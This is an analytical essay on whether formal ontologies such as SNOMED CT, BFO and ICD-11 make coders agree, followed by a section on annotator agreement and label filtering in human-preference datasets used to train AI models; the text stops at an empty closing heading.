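A reasoner is a program that derives the consequences of axioms. SNOMED CT defines "emergency procedure" as a procedure whose priority is emergency. The reasoner checks whether the appendectomy's five conditions include these two. They do, so every laparoscopic emergency appendectomy is an emergency procedure, and the reasoner adds this link even if no author thought of it.

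A value in a definition also covers more specific values. For example, "bacterial pneumonia" has the causative agent "bacteria", and a pneumonia caused by *Streptococcus pneumoniae* falls under it because that organism is a kind of bacterium.

A reasoner can also compare expressions that people have built in different ways. It replaces each defined concept with its definition, merges the conditions and drops any that follow from the others. The result is a normal form, a standard way of writing the expression. Here are the normal forms of four ways to record the woman's operation, all with the parent "procedure":

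| What the user recorded | Method | Site | Device | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laparoscopic emergency appendectomy | excision | appendix | laparoscope | emergency |
| Laparoscopic appendectomy + emergency | excision | appendix | laparoscope | emergency |
| Laparoscopic appendectomy | excision | appendix | laparoscope | – |
| Appendectomy + emergency | excision | appendix | – | emergency |

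The first two have the same normal form and therefore the same meaning. "Laparoscopic appendectomy" and "appendectomy + emergency" are both true of the woman, but each leaves something out, and neither is more general than the other. If one coder chose the first of these and another chose the second, an exact-match measure would count a disagreement. A reasoner could show that both coders had recorded an appendectomy and differed only in the details they added.

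The comparison works only if people build expressions in the permitted way. For example, SNOMED CT requires users to record a disease's site and its abnormal tissue as separate attributes of the disease. If a user attached the site to the abnormal tissue instead, the expression would have a different normal form and the reasoner could miss the match.

### Defined and primitive concepts

Appendectomy is a fully defined concept. Other concepts are primitive, meaning their axioms give necessary conditions but no sufficient ones. A reasoner can therefore infer what is true of every case of a primitive concept, but it cannot recognize a new case from its properties.

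In SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT May 2026 International Edition* (2026), for example, seven concepts for kinds of primary osteoarthritis became fully defined. But their definitions start from the parent "primary osteoarthritis", which is itself primitive, meaning that its axioms do not fully state what makes an osteoarthritis primary. A reader has to know that doctors use the word "primary" when they can find no underlying cause, such as an old injury.

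Ceusters and Pengput counted 358,723 active concepts in the November 2022 release, of which 36.5% were fully defined and the rest were primitive. The share varied by subject. Every clinical drug concept was fully defined, perhaps because ingredients, strength and form are enough to identify a drug. Many diseases are harder to define, especially when their cause is unknown.

Even full definitions rely on primitives, which are concepts without a full definition of their own. According to Ceusters and Pengput, SNOMED CT has no formal definitions for its most general concepts or for attributes such as "finding site". Written documentation explains them instead, but it does not always fit the logic. The documentation describes a clinical finding as the "active acquisition" of information, but SNOMED CT classes every disease as a clinical finding. Taken literally, this would make a broken leg an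 act of gathering information. Elsewhere, the documentation describes diseases as lasting abnormal states of the patient, which is clearly what doctors mean.

Better documentation could remove this contradiction, but formal ontologies would still need documentation. *What's a "disease"?* (2015) points out that every formal system has primitive terms that somebody must explain outside the system.

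### What a code stands for

Researchers disagree about what those explanations should refer to. In an influential 1998 argument, James Cimino, a specialist in medical informatics, proposed that terminologies should be made up of concepts, each "an embodiment of a particular meaning". *From Concepts to Clinical Reality* (Smith, 2006) summarizes the main requirements: each concept must have exactly one meaning, no two concepts may share a meaning, and a concept's meaning must never change.

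The philosopher Barry Smith objects that Cimino's approach provides nothing to check the meanings against. He traces the approach to Eugen Wüster, an Austrian engineer who began developing a theory of terminology in the 1930s and held that words refer to people's thoughts. If two doctors think differently about hepatitis, comparing their thoughts will not show which is right. Smith argues instead that codes should stand for kinds of thing in the world, a view called realism. "Bilharzia" and "schistosomiasis" name one disease. Doctors could once have agreed that the two words had different meanings, and only research on the disease could have shown them that they were wrong.

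The dispute affects how to interpret agreement among coders. If a code stands for a meaning people have settled on, agreement among competent coders is strong evidence that they are using it correctly. But if the code stands for a kind of disease, coders could all agree and still be putting two diseases under one code.

Realism is most convincing for infections and other diseases with a known cause, and less helpful for conditions that have no natural boundary. Smith, in *New Desiderata for Biomedical Terminologies*, accepts that "obesity" and "hypertension" depend on thresholds that physicians set by consensus and may later change. The standard for coding these conditions correctly is therefore an agreement among physicians.

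The choice also affects the logic. SNOMED CT places "fracture of radius and ulna", a break in both bones of the forearm, under both "fracture of radius" and "fracture of ulna", so that a search for either will find the patient. A realist would object that two fractures cannot be one kind of fracture. Stefan Schulz and colleagues proposed reading such codes as situations, meaning periods of a patient's life during which the patient has a condition. Someone with both fractures is then in both situations, so both classifications hold. *What's a "disease"?* reports that SNOMED's maintainers and the group aligning it with ICD have largely accepted this reading. However, "fracture of radius" then refers to having the fracture rather than to the fracture itself, and most doctors would not understand the term that way.

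### How to record doubt

A common objection to realism is that medical records contain what doctors believe, and doctors are sometimes unsure or wrong. Suppose one doctor hears a heart murmur and another, examining the same patient, does not. If the record states both findings as facts about the heart, it contradicts itself. Alan Rector, a researcher on medical terminologies, therefore argued in 1991 that records should contain observations. "The first doctor heard a murmur" and "the second doctor heard none" can both be true. Doubtful diagnoses raise a similar problem, because a patient with "possible appendicitis" may not have appendicitis, in which case the code has nothing to stand for.

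Smith answers that beliefs are also part of the world. A record can therefore contain facts about the patient and facts about who believed what, and when. He adds that recording only beliefs would not prevent errors, since people can also be wrong about what a doctor saw or thought.

In *Diagnosis, misdiagnosis, lucky guess, hearsay, and more*, Hogan and Ceusters apply this approach to an invented patient, Mr Jones, who has type 2 diabetes. In one scenario, a doctor mistakenly records type 1. The diagnosis still refers to Mr Jones, his disease and type 1 diabetes, all of which exist, but it is wrong about how they are related. In another scenario, a fortune-teller correctly concludes from a horoscope that Mr Jones has type 2 diabetes. This conclusion would get the same code as a doctor's correct diagnosis, so a record also has to show where each statement came from.

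Many existing codes mix information about a disease with information about its diagnosis. *The Ontology-Epistemology Divide* (Bodenreider, Smith and Burgun, 2004) gives the example of an American ICD-9 code for tuberculosis of the adrenal glands in which a microscope did not reveal the bacteria but a laboratory culture did. Which test revealed the bacteria does not change what disease the patient has. Similarly, "probable tubo-ovarian abscess" combines an illness with a doctor's confidence in the diagnosis.

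Leftover categories create a related problem, because their meaning depends on the categories around them. ICD-10 and Clinical Terms Version 3, another coding system, both contain "cystic fibrosis with other manifestations". But Clinical Terms Version 3 also has a category for cystic fibrosis without meconium ileus, a bowel blockage in newborns, so some patients who belong under "other" in ICD-10 belong elsewhere in that system. Two coders could each follow their own system correctly and use the same label for different groups of patients.

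Bodenreider and colleagues side with the realists but accept names that include a doctor's knowledge, as long as nobody mistakes them for separate diseases. Cimino also moved towards the middle, replying to Smith in 2006 that terminologies need both concepts and kinds of thing in the world. The remaining disagreement is largely about where to record doubt, and either solution preserves more information than the English ICD rule of coding "probable appendicitis" as appendicitis.

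### Separate contexts in Cyc

Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984, is a much broader ontology than the medical ones. Its builders wrote everyday knowledge as axioms, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once. In classical logic, a single contradiction lets a reasoner prove anything, so a large collection of axioms from different fields is hard to keep usable. Cyc's builders therefore divided the axioms into contexts called microtheories. Each is supposed to be consistent, but it may contradict another. One can contain the axiom that vampires do not exist, while another, about Bram Stoker's novel, contains the axiom that Dracula is a vampire.

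These two contexts can share a single meaning of "vampire", because they differ only over whether any exist. Other conflicts affect meaning. A tomato is a vegetable in cooking but not in botany, so a system that accommodates both can't use one set of axioms for "vegetable" everywhere. Microtheories can still have much in common, because they can inherit general axioms, but somebody has to decide which context applies to a new case.

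Medical researchers face the same decision when they define a group of patients. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* recommends using the SNOMED CT hierarchy for this, but warns that researchers may not want every subtype it includes. For instance, a study of diabetes may or may not need to count gestational diabetes, which begins in pregnancy.

### What SNOMED CT gained from logic

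SNOMED CT's codes have stayed the same across languages and changes of name. Lee, Minshall and Lau (2026), in *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework*, report that more than 80 countries use it. The US National Library of Medicine distributes it, and the library's *SNOMED CT International Edition* (2026) lists monthly releases and a Spanish edition. A doctor who chooses a concept by its Spanish name records the same code as one who chooses it by its English name. In May 2026, "idiopathic osteoarthritis" became "primary osteoarthritis" but kept the code 239862000.

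When SNOMED International withdraws a concept, it normally keeps its number and records the reason, so that old records remain readable. By December 2025 it had withdrawn 38,888 concepts as duplicates and 32,800 as ambiguous, according to Lee and colleagues. These withdrawals put two of Cimino's requirements into practice and show how many opportunities for disagreement the system once contained. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) describes the withdrawal of three laboratory concepts, including one called "feature of entity", because they were vague or not clinically useful.

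Second, formal ontologies let researchers retrieve records by class. A search for emergency procedures can find every emergency appendectomy, whether the person who recorded it chose a ready-made concept or built an expression, and the researcher does not have to list all the possible operations.

Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, tested how errors in the hierarchy affect such searches. They used 567 million diagnosis records from a database of about 7 million Americans, and translated ICD codes into SNOMED CT where necessary. A search for a disease returned everyone with that code or the code of any subtype. Missing links caused searches to overlook patients, and wrong links added patients who did not belong. For a missing link, they calculated

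recall = patients found / patients who would be found with the link in place

For example, a 2019 release of SNOMED CT did not classify inflammation of the anterior tibial vein, in the lower leg, as a type of inflammation of the tibial vein. If a search for the broader condition had found 90 patients and missed 10 for this reason, its recall would have been 90%. Searches for even broader conditions could have missed the same patients.

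Hao and colleagues found that 407 missing links significantly reduced recall and that 48 wrong links significantly reduced precision, the share of retrieved patients who belonged in the results. Statistical significance means little here, because a missing link can never increase recall and a wrong one can never increase precision. The calculations are more useful for showing maintainers which errors affect the most patients. But they assume that every diagnosis code is correct, so they measure how well a search finds codes rather than people who are ill.

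Logic also helps maintainers find and correct errors. In 2011, Alan Rector, Sam Brandt and Thomas Schneider examined how SNOMED CT classified common diagnoses. Its hierarchy treated diabetes as a disease of the abdomen, placed the arteries of the foot in the abdomen and failed to classify a heart attack as ischaemic heart disease. They concluded that they could not use the hierarchy in their own applications without major changes.

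Such results can follow from definitions that look reasonable on their own. If an author gives the pancreas as the site of diabetes, and the pancreas is in the abdomen, a reasoner will classify diabetes as an abdominal disease. Rector and his co-authors traced errors to their source, changed the axiom they suspected and ran the reasoner again to check that the change had only the intended effects. Most of the problems were systematic, so one correction could repair many concepts. In an ordinary list of codes, the same mistakes might have gone unnoticed, or somebody would have had to correct them one by one.

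The reasoner did not flag these absurd conclusions, however, because placing an artery of the foot in the abdomen is not a logical contradiction unless an axiom rules it out. People who knew anatomy had to notice the mistakes.

Automatic methods have since found many missing links, but they also depend on information outside the axioms. Hao and colleagues collected 812 missing links from six earlier studies. Each study used the words in concept names to find candidates, which medical or terminology experts then confirmed. By September 2023, SNOMED CT contained 368 of the 812 links.

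### From axioms to patients

A reasoner can place concept 174041007 under concept 373110003 using only the links between numbers, without any information about surgery. If somebody swapped the words "left" and "right" in every name in SNOMED CT, the reasoner's output would be the same, but coders would record the wrong side of the body. The axioms constrain how codes relate to one another, but coders rely on names, training and medical knowledge to connect a code with a patient.

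More detailed axioms would reduce the room for interpretation but not eliminate it. Suppose the surgeon had started the woman's appendectomy with a laparoscope but had to finish it through a larger cut. The operation used a laparoscope, so it seems to meet every condition in the definition, and one coder might record a laparoscopic appendectomy. Another might reserve that code for operations completed by keyhole surgery. SNOMED International could add a condition about how the operation ended, but coders would then have to decide whether a keyhole cut still counts as one if the surgeon widened it by two centimetres to get the appendix out.

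## Tests of whether formal definitions make people agree

The example of the widened keyhole cut shows that coders can disagree about a formal definition. Researchers have measured how often this happens by asking experts to apply formal categories, by using logic to compare codes already assigned, and by having people code the same material in more than one system.

### Travel in the Basic Formal Ontology

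The Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) is a set of very general categories, such as object, quality and process. Its developers wanted researchers in different branches of biology and medicine to describe their data consistently. According to *Capabilities* (2024), BFO defines its terms both in logic and in ordinary language. It is realist in Barry Smith's sense, and its categories exclude one another, so everything should have exactly one correct place.

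Stevens, Lord and colleagues (2018) tested whether experts in Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) put things in the correct BFO categories, in *Measuring Expert Performance at Manually Classifying Domain Entities under Upper Ontology Classes*. They invited 16 people who had contributed to BFO, and eight took part. Each expert read short descriptions of 46 things from everyday travel, such as "I like drinking a beer with my pizza", and chose a category for each. Three of the researchers had together decided the correct answers beforehand.

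The experts matched the panel on 51% of the entities. Fleiss' kappa among the experts was 0.52, which, with so many categories to choose from, means two experts gave the same answer a little more than half the time.

| Entity | Panel's category | Experts who chose it | Experts' most common category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus driver | Role | 8 of 8 | Role (8) |
| To wash | Function | 3 of 8 | Process (5) |
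| Take-off time | Temporal interval | 3 of 8 | Temporal instant (4) |
| Moment | Spatiotemporal instant | 2 of 8 | Temporal instant (3) |
| Clubbing | Process aggregate | 0 of 8 | Process (7) |
| Vacation location | Spatial region | 0 of 8 | Site (6) |
| Flood plain | Spatiotemporal interval | 0 of 8 | Site (7) |

All eight experts agreed with the panel on ten entities, including a person, a tourist and a tendency to attract mosquito bites. On nine others, no expert agreed with the panel, which had classified seven of them as regions of space or space-time.

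BFO distinguishes a spatial region, which is a part of space itself, from a site, such as a bay or a hotel room. The panel put "vacation location" under spatial region. One expert objected that BFO's regions stay fixed while the earth moves through them, so a holiday resort occupies a different region from one moment to the next. Stevens and colleagues accept that they may have been wrong, and add that BFO doesn't define the frame of reference for its regions.

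The description of clubbing was "We went clubbing every night, because I like many people dancing together." The panel thought that each person's dancing was a separate process, which made clubbing an aggregate. Seven experts chose a single process, perhaps because everybody was dancing in one place to the same music. Both answers are defensible, because the description leaves unclear whether a crowd's dancing is one process or many.

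On clubbing and flood plains, the experts nearly all agreed with one another and disagreed with the panel, so the 51% understates how consistent they were. If the most popular answer to each question counts as correct, they were right 69% of the time. Some descriptions may also have been unclear, because the panel had avoided any wording that would give the answer away.

The experts were usually less confident about the entities on which they did not match the panel (the correlation between confidence and matching was 0.64). This made their ratings more useful than those of the three SNOMED CT coding companies, which disagreed about which of their codings were certain. But the experts' average confidence about clubbing was 4.25 out of 5. Confidence ratings can identify questions that people find hard, but they may miss questions on which two groups hold different settled views.

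Stevens and colleagues had expected experts to do much better with widely used categories. They counted how many ontologies in a large biomedical collection used each category, and found a correlation of 0.52 with how often the experts matched the panel. Usage accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between categories. The experts always matched the panel on "role", which appeared in 24% of the ontologies, but only 38% of the time on "function", which appeared in 20%. These figures are rough, because most categories had two test entities and "function" had one. Everyone also answered the questions in the same order, and results were worse in the second half, either because the experts were tired or the later questions were harder.

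### Comparing codes by their logic

Coders who choose different codes may still mean the same thing, and a reasoner can sometimes detect this. In 2008, Andrews and colleagues tried this on the codes that the three companies had assigned to 319 research questions. They used a program to convert each coding to its normal form, then compared the companies in pairs, for a total of 957 comparisons.

No two companies had equivalent codings for more than 33% of the questions. For about half of the questions, a pair's codings were logically related, usually because one was more general than the other. A researcher looking for everyone with the broader condition could then find both codings with one search. For the remaining questions, the program found no relation.

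Formal reasoning could resolve so few of the disagreements partly because, in many of them, the coders had chosen different meanings. A reasoner can only reconcile different ways of expressing the same meaning. If one company codes "seizure" and another codes "history of seizure", a reasoner should treat the codes as different, because a patient can have had seizures in the past and none now.

The reasoner also can't reconcile all the different ways coders express the same meaning. Most SNOMED CT concepts are primitive, meaning they lack a sufficient formal definition. If one coder picks a primitive concept and another builds the same meaning from several codes, the reasoner can't infer that the two are equivalent.

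Full definitions help only if they are consistent. *Evaluating lexical similarity and modeling discrepancies in the procedure hierarchy* (Agrawal, 2018) examined 50 sets of SNOMED CT procedures with similar names. In 58% of the sets, at least one concept had an inconsistent definition or position in the hierarchy. The method was designed to select sets likely to contain such problems, so the rate for SNOMED CT as a whole is probably lower.

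The program that Andrews and colleagues used is also out of date. According to SNOMED International's *normal form transformation*, changes to the logic in July 2019 made comparing normal forms unreliable, and users should have a reasoner classify the expressions instead. Repeating the experiment with current definitions and software might reveal more equivalent codings, but "seizure" and "history of seizure" would still be different.

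Andrews and colleagues concluded that differences between coders seem inescapable and called for clearer, perhaps simpler, rules. *Digitalization of the Mandatory Notifications System for Infectious Diseases in Germany* describes a similar problem. The system's developers had to build "mucosal bleeding" from "bleeding" and the site "mucous membrane". SNOMED CT allows this expression, but each organisation can decide whether to use it. The paper therefore recommends a national standard for such expressions.

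### More and less formal vocabularies

The experiment with the three companies had no comparison group that used a less formal vocabulary. ASSESS CT, the European project whose English-language disagreements Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues analysed for their causes, did compare vocabularies. *Quantitative analysis of manual annotation of clinical text samples* (Miñarro-Giménez, Cornet and colleagues, 2019) reports the results for several languages. Annotators coded the same 20 short texts once with SNOMED CT alone and once with a set of other terminologies, including ICD-10. Agreement was measured with a loose alpha, which counts annotators as agreeing if they chose the same codes, and a strict alpha, which also requires the same rating of how well the codes covered the text.

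| Language | SNOMED CT, strict | Other terminologies, strict | SNOMED CT, loose | Other terminologies, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Swedish | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Dutch | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| French | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

In English, agreement did not differ significantly between the vocabularies. In the other three languages, it was higher with the less formal set, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the vocabularies generally did not differ significantly.

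Translation is a likely reason. The Swedish version of SNOMED CT had only one name for each concept, so an annotator who searched for a synonym might not find the concept. The Dutch and French versions were unfinished. The fairest comparison is therefore in English, where SNOMED CT made no difference to agreement, even though the alternative set offered seven times as many concepts.

The comparison tests SNOMED CT as a whole rather than its logic. The project's browser did not support post-coordination, and the alphas were calculated without credit for logically close codes. The other set also included a formal ontology of anatomy.

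Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues suspect that the annotators understood the concepts differently, and suggest that definitions in ordinary language might help. In their earlier analysis, they had noted that many SNOMED CT concepts have logical axioms but only a few have such definitions. To work out what a concept meant, annotators often had little more than its name and its place in the hierarchy.

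The Gene Ontology is a vocabulary for what proteins do, which biological processes they take part in and where in the cell they act. It had about 18,000 terms in 2005. The terms have formal definitions, and curators must read a term's definition before using it. In *An evaluation of GO annotation retrieval for BioCreAtIvE and GOA*, Camon, Barrell and colleagues (2005) had three trained curators exchange papers so that two of them independently coded each of 30 papers.

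The curators chose the same term 39% of the time. In another 19% of cases, one curator's term was a parent or child of the other's, and in 43% the terms came from different lines of the hierarchy (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). But when the three reviewed the terms together, they judged 94% of them correct and found that a curator working alone had recorded 72% of the valid terms.

Omissions therefore account for much of the low agreement. If two curators independently find 72% of the valid terms, both will find 52% of them and at least one will find 92%. Only 56% of the terms on their combined list would be on both lists, even if neither curator chose a wrong term. If Camon and colleagues calculated their percentages from such combined lists, omissions could explain most of the gap between 39% and full agreement. The curators may have been lenient when they reviewed their own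 work, but a better definition would not have helped a curator who overlooked a sentence in the paper.

Some of the 43% may also have been near matches that the hierarchy failed to reveal. *Accelerating annotation of articles via automated approaches*, a later study of Gene Ontology curators, found that terms for the same experiment could lie in completely different areas of the hierarchy. The researchers grouped similar terms by hand instead of relying on it. In one example, curators had used nine different terms for three underlying ideas.

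### Better results with ICD-11

The most favourable evidence comes from a test of ICD-11's new section on chronic pain. In *Classification of chronic pain for the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11)*, Barke, Korwisi and colleagues (2021) tested the section with 177 clinicians from 35 countries, most of them physicians. After about 15 minutes of training, the clinicians coded the names of 18 pain conditions in both ICD-10 and ICD-11, starting with one or the other at random.

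| | ICD-10 | ICD-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct codes, all 18 conditions | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| – 6 conditions of chronic primary pain | 70.8% | 62.2% |
| – 12 conditions of chronic secondary pain | 27.2% | 63.8% |
| Clinician had no difficulty | 47.2% | 86.6% |
| Clinician saw no ambiguity | 29.1% | 75.5% |

This is a large improvement, and higher accuracy usually brings higher agreement. If every condition had been equally hard, two clinicians would both have chosen the right code 40% of the time with ICD-11 and 18% with ICD-10.

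All of the gain came from secondary pain, which accompanies another disease such as cancer. ICD-10 had no single code for nine of the 18 conditions, so the clinicians had to combine a code for the cause with a general code for chronic pain, and most did not. For six of the other nine conditions, accuracy was similar in the two systems. It was higher with ICD-11 for fibromyalgia and higher with ICD-10 for tension-type headache and non-specific back pain, for which the test version of ICD-11 did not yet have a specific code. A ready-made code helped most, which fits the Chinese ICD-11 pilot, where coders did worse on statements that required post-coordination.

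Clearer wording could also have contributed. In *Chronic Pain in the ICD-11*, Barke, Korwisi and Rief (2022) explain that each new diagnosis has explicit criteria, usually four to seven, which are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. A full definition in SNOMED CT has the same structure, but the ICD-11 criteria are in ordinary language and clinicians can apply them to a patient. Chronic pain, for instance, must last or recur for more than three months, whereas ICD-10's code for low back pain did not distinguish chronic from acute pain. But the criteria probably had little effect on accuracy in this test, because the clinicians received the name of each condition and only had to find its code. The criteria may have done more to reduce the clinicians' sense of ambiguity.

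The clinicians also had a special search tool for ICD-11 but only a browser for ICD-10. The tool probably made ICD-11 codes easier to find, but if it had been the main reason for the higher accuracy, accuracy should also have risen for most of the conditions that both systems covered. The clinicians' greater familiarity with ICD-10 may have hidden some of the tool's benefit, though.

The developers of the new section ran the test themselves and chose the conditions to represent the section's range, which favoured ICD-11. Comparing the accuracy and ambiguity figures shows that, in at least one answer in ten, a clinician using ICD-11 chose the wrong code without seeing any ambiguity.

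In *Field testing a new ICD coding system*, Eastwood, Southern and colleagues (2022) had six professional coders recode 2,896 hospital records from Calgary, Canada, in a test version of ICD-11. The coders did not see the codes that hospital staff had already assigned in ICD-10-CA, the Canadian version of ICD-10. Eastwood and colleagues compared the two sets of codes for the main condition in 2,018 records and found a complete match in 69.5% and a partial match in 16.8%. They report the total, 86.3%, as matching.

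A complete match required two coders to pick the same condition and two classifications to express it the same way, so 69.5% is a good result. Some partial matches are generous, such as those pairing a stone in the ureter with a stone in the kidney, or gastritis with an intestinal infection by *E. coli*.

These figures measure how well the two systems correspond, not whether ICD-11 makes coders more consistent. The trial could not test consistency across the two systems because it had no records that two people had each coded in ICD-10-CA. It did measure agreement between pairs of coders using ICD-11. After 40 records, kappa for the main condition was only 0.50, although the coders had had 20 hours of classes and 40 hours of practice. They discussed their differences, consulted experts and continued training, and kappa reached 0.88 by the time they had coded 60 records. This measured agreement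 only on broad codes, such as a heart attack of any type. Since the coders used the same classification throughout, the discussions and practice are a more likely cause of the improvement than anything in ICD-11's structure.

The coders had the most trouble with harm caused by health care, such as an injury during treatment. At the first hospital, they recorded harm in only 31.3% of the cases in which nurses had found it. Eastwood and colleagues think the figure may be low partly because they had not defined each harm for the teams. The nurses relied on their clinical knowledge and the coders on the existing Canadian coding rules.

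### Whether formalisation failed

None of these studies gave the same people the same records with and without logical definitions, so none isolates the effect of those definitions. Most of the coders never used them. They searched for a name, looked at the options and chose one. The results therefore don't show that formalisation failed, but they give little support to the hope that it would make people agree by itself.

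A more sympathetic explanation is that the work is unfinished, but more definitions alone are unlikely to be enough. Full definitions for more concepts would let a reasoner recognise more cases where coders express one meaning in two ways, and more definitions in words might help coders choose. BFO has both kinds, and people who had helped to develop it still disagreed about half the time. Doctors coding appendicitis should agree more often, because BFO's categories are unusually abstract.

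I find it more plausible that formal ontologies solved the different problem of keeping concepts consistent with one another. About 600 open-source projects use BFO, according to *Capabilities*, and it has become an international standard. *DOLCE* (2023) describes another set of general categories, which has remained stable for twenty years and helps connect data from fields as different as manufacturing and cultural heritage. Stevens and colleagues also cite some evidence that such categories make ontologies more consistent. Wide use suggests that developers find the categories useful for combining their work, but it does not show that people apply them in the same way.

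Logic can also expose a disagreement that would otherwise go unnoticed. Suppose two teams build databases about land use. One classifies a flood plain as a site, as seven of the eight experts did, and the other as a spatiotemporal interval, as the panel did. In BFO, a site persists through time, whereas a spatiotemporal interval belongs with processes and other things that unfold in time, and nothing can be both. When the teams merge their databases, a reasoner will detect the contradiction, and the teams will have to ask each other what they meant by "flood plain".

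## Agreement among people who compare AI answers

In the early projects that made human feedback a standard training method, people agreed on 63% to 77% of comparisons, while guessing would have produced 50% agreement.

In OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), researchers trained paid labellers to compare summaries of online posts and gave them regular feedback. The labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. In OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model that followed instructions, labellers who had passed a screening test agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Anthropic collected its helpful-and-harmless data (HH-RLHF), published in 2022, it let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, and they agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

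By the formula for two options, 73% agreement implies that about 16% of labels are wrong, and 63% implies about 25%. If Anthropic's researchers had always been right, the crowdworkers would have been wrong 37% of the time.

### Recent datasets

Newer projects often ask how much better an answer is as well as which one is better. They tend to report a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size:

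weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between two people / average squared difference expected by chance)

On a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), two people at opposite ends differ by 6, which is squared to give a penalty of 36. Two people with slight preferences in opposite directions, −1 and 1, get a penalty of 4, but so do two people who choose 1 and 3 and therefore prefer the same answer. A weighted kappa therefore mixes disagreement about which answer is better with disagreement about how much better it is, while a standard Bradley–Terry reward model learns only from which answer people prefer.

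Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculated this statistic in *Diverging Preferences* for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose individual labels had not been public before. People compared two answers directly in MultiPref, but in HelpSteer2 they scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the difference between the scores served as the preference. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had people compare the HelpSteer2 answers directly as well. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA then extended the method to more than 40,000 pairs.

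| Dataset | Who judged | People per pair | Ties | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 189 people recruited online, screened partly by education | 4 | Yes | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 people in the United States | 3–5 | Yes, by equal scores | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, before filtering | People hired through the same data company | 3–5 | No | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, after filtering | More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions | 3–5 | No | 0.890 |

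HelpSteer3 annotators who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, those who judged code needed experience as software engineers, and those who judged answers in other languages had to be fluent. All annotators followed written guidelines and justified each choice in a sentence or two. They could search the internet but could not use AI tools. The way NVIDIA filtered the labels, rather than the use of specialists and guidelines, could explain most of the kappa of 0.890.

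### How filtering raises agreement

Wang and colleagues report kappa at each stage of filtering HelpSteer2-Preference. For each pair of answers, they kept only the three labels closest to one another. They then dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three labels were more than two points apart. Kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.843. Finally, they dropped the pairs whose average rounded to zero, another 22%, and kappa reached 0.878.

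Keeping the closest labels can produce agreement where none exists. Suppose five people each toss a coin to choose between "slightly better" for the first answer and "slightly better" for the second. At least three will always match. The filter keeps those three, so the remaining labels agree and the pair enters the training data with a clear winner. If only three people had tossed coins and split two to one, the average would have rounded to zero and the filter would have removed the pair. Whether a disputed pair is kept therefore depends partly on how many people judged it.

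HelpSteer3 used the same rules for outliers and large disagreements, and its kappa was calculated on the labels that remained. Wang and colleagues credit the agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering together, but they don't report agreement on the raw labels, which is needed to separate these effects. Agreement was almost the same on the science (0.894), code (0.897) and general (0.896) questions. Expertise may still make a difference, because the filter would have removed many of the labels on which specialists and generalists might have differed.

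Dropping disputed pairs can be sensible when a developer wants clean training data. NVIDIA's team notes that a large disagreement may mean that the comparison was too subjective or that someone missed something important. Filtering removes both kinds of pair, so the remaining data contain few oversights and little ambiguity, however common both were in the original choices.

### What a tie option changes

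Allowing ties can affect the agreement figure as much as who the judges are. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two human judges compared research ideas generated by AI systems. They gave the same answer 44% of the time, but contradicted each other only 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one judge preferred an idea and the other called a tie.

If everyone who called a tie had instead picked an answer by tossing a coin, the judges would have agreed at most 67% of the time. A report could therefore describe the same opinions as 44%, 67% or 90% agreement. The sample was also small, and the confidence interval for exact matches was 30% to 58%.

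Wang and colleagues left out the tie option in HelpSteer2-Preference to stop people from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for differences. This may have worked for pairs with a small but real difference. When there was no difference, people had to invent a preference, and the resulting label looks the same as one based on careful judgment.

### Noise estimates from an algorithm

Most preference data have only one label per pair, so researchers cannot measure agreement. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the share of wrong labels with Cleanlab, an open-source program. Cleanlab usually trains a classifier on part of the data and uses it to predict the labels of the rest, repeating this with different parts until every label has a prediction from a classifier that was not trained on it. It then flags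 labels that these predictions contradict with high confidence.

The program flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer (the first dataset in NVIDIA's series), 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP, whose preferences come from online forums. It flagged 6.1% in UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI model, and 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, whose labels come from people and AI.

Pan and colleagues treat these shares as noise ratios, but a flag means only that the classifier predicted a different label. Their method scores each answer on its own rather than in pairs. They count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in its training set, which suggests that they labeled each answer good if it won its comparison and bad if it lost. Suppose an excellent answer loses to a slightly better one, and in another comparison a poor answer beats a worse one. A classifier that sees one answer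 at a time would predict that the excellent answer is good and the poor one is bad, so it could flag both labels even though both human choices were right.

Unusual preferences cause a similar problem. If most people prefer long answers, a classifier trained on their labels may flag the label of someone who deliberately chose a short one. The classifier will also miss errors that people share, such as overlooking false claims in confident answers.

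The low figure for HelpSteer is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes a successor dataset with more quality control, yet reports an initial weighted kappa of only 0.465 for helpfulness scores, which rose to 0.706 after reviewers checked them. Pan and colleagues also reduced HelpSteer's five-point scores to two classes for their experiments, above the median or not. If they did the same before running Cleanlab, disagreements between the two lowest scores would have disappeared.

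The estimates are more useful for deciding which labels somebody should check by reading both answers.

### What people disagree about

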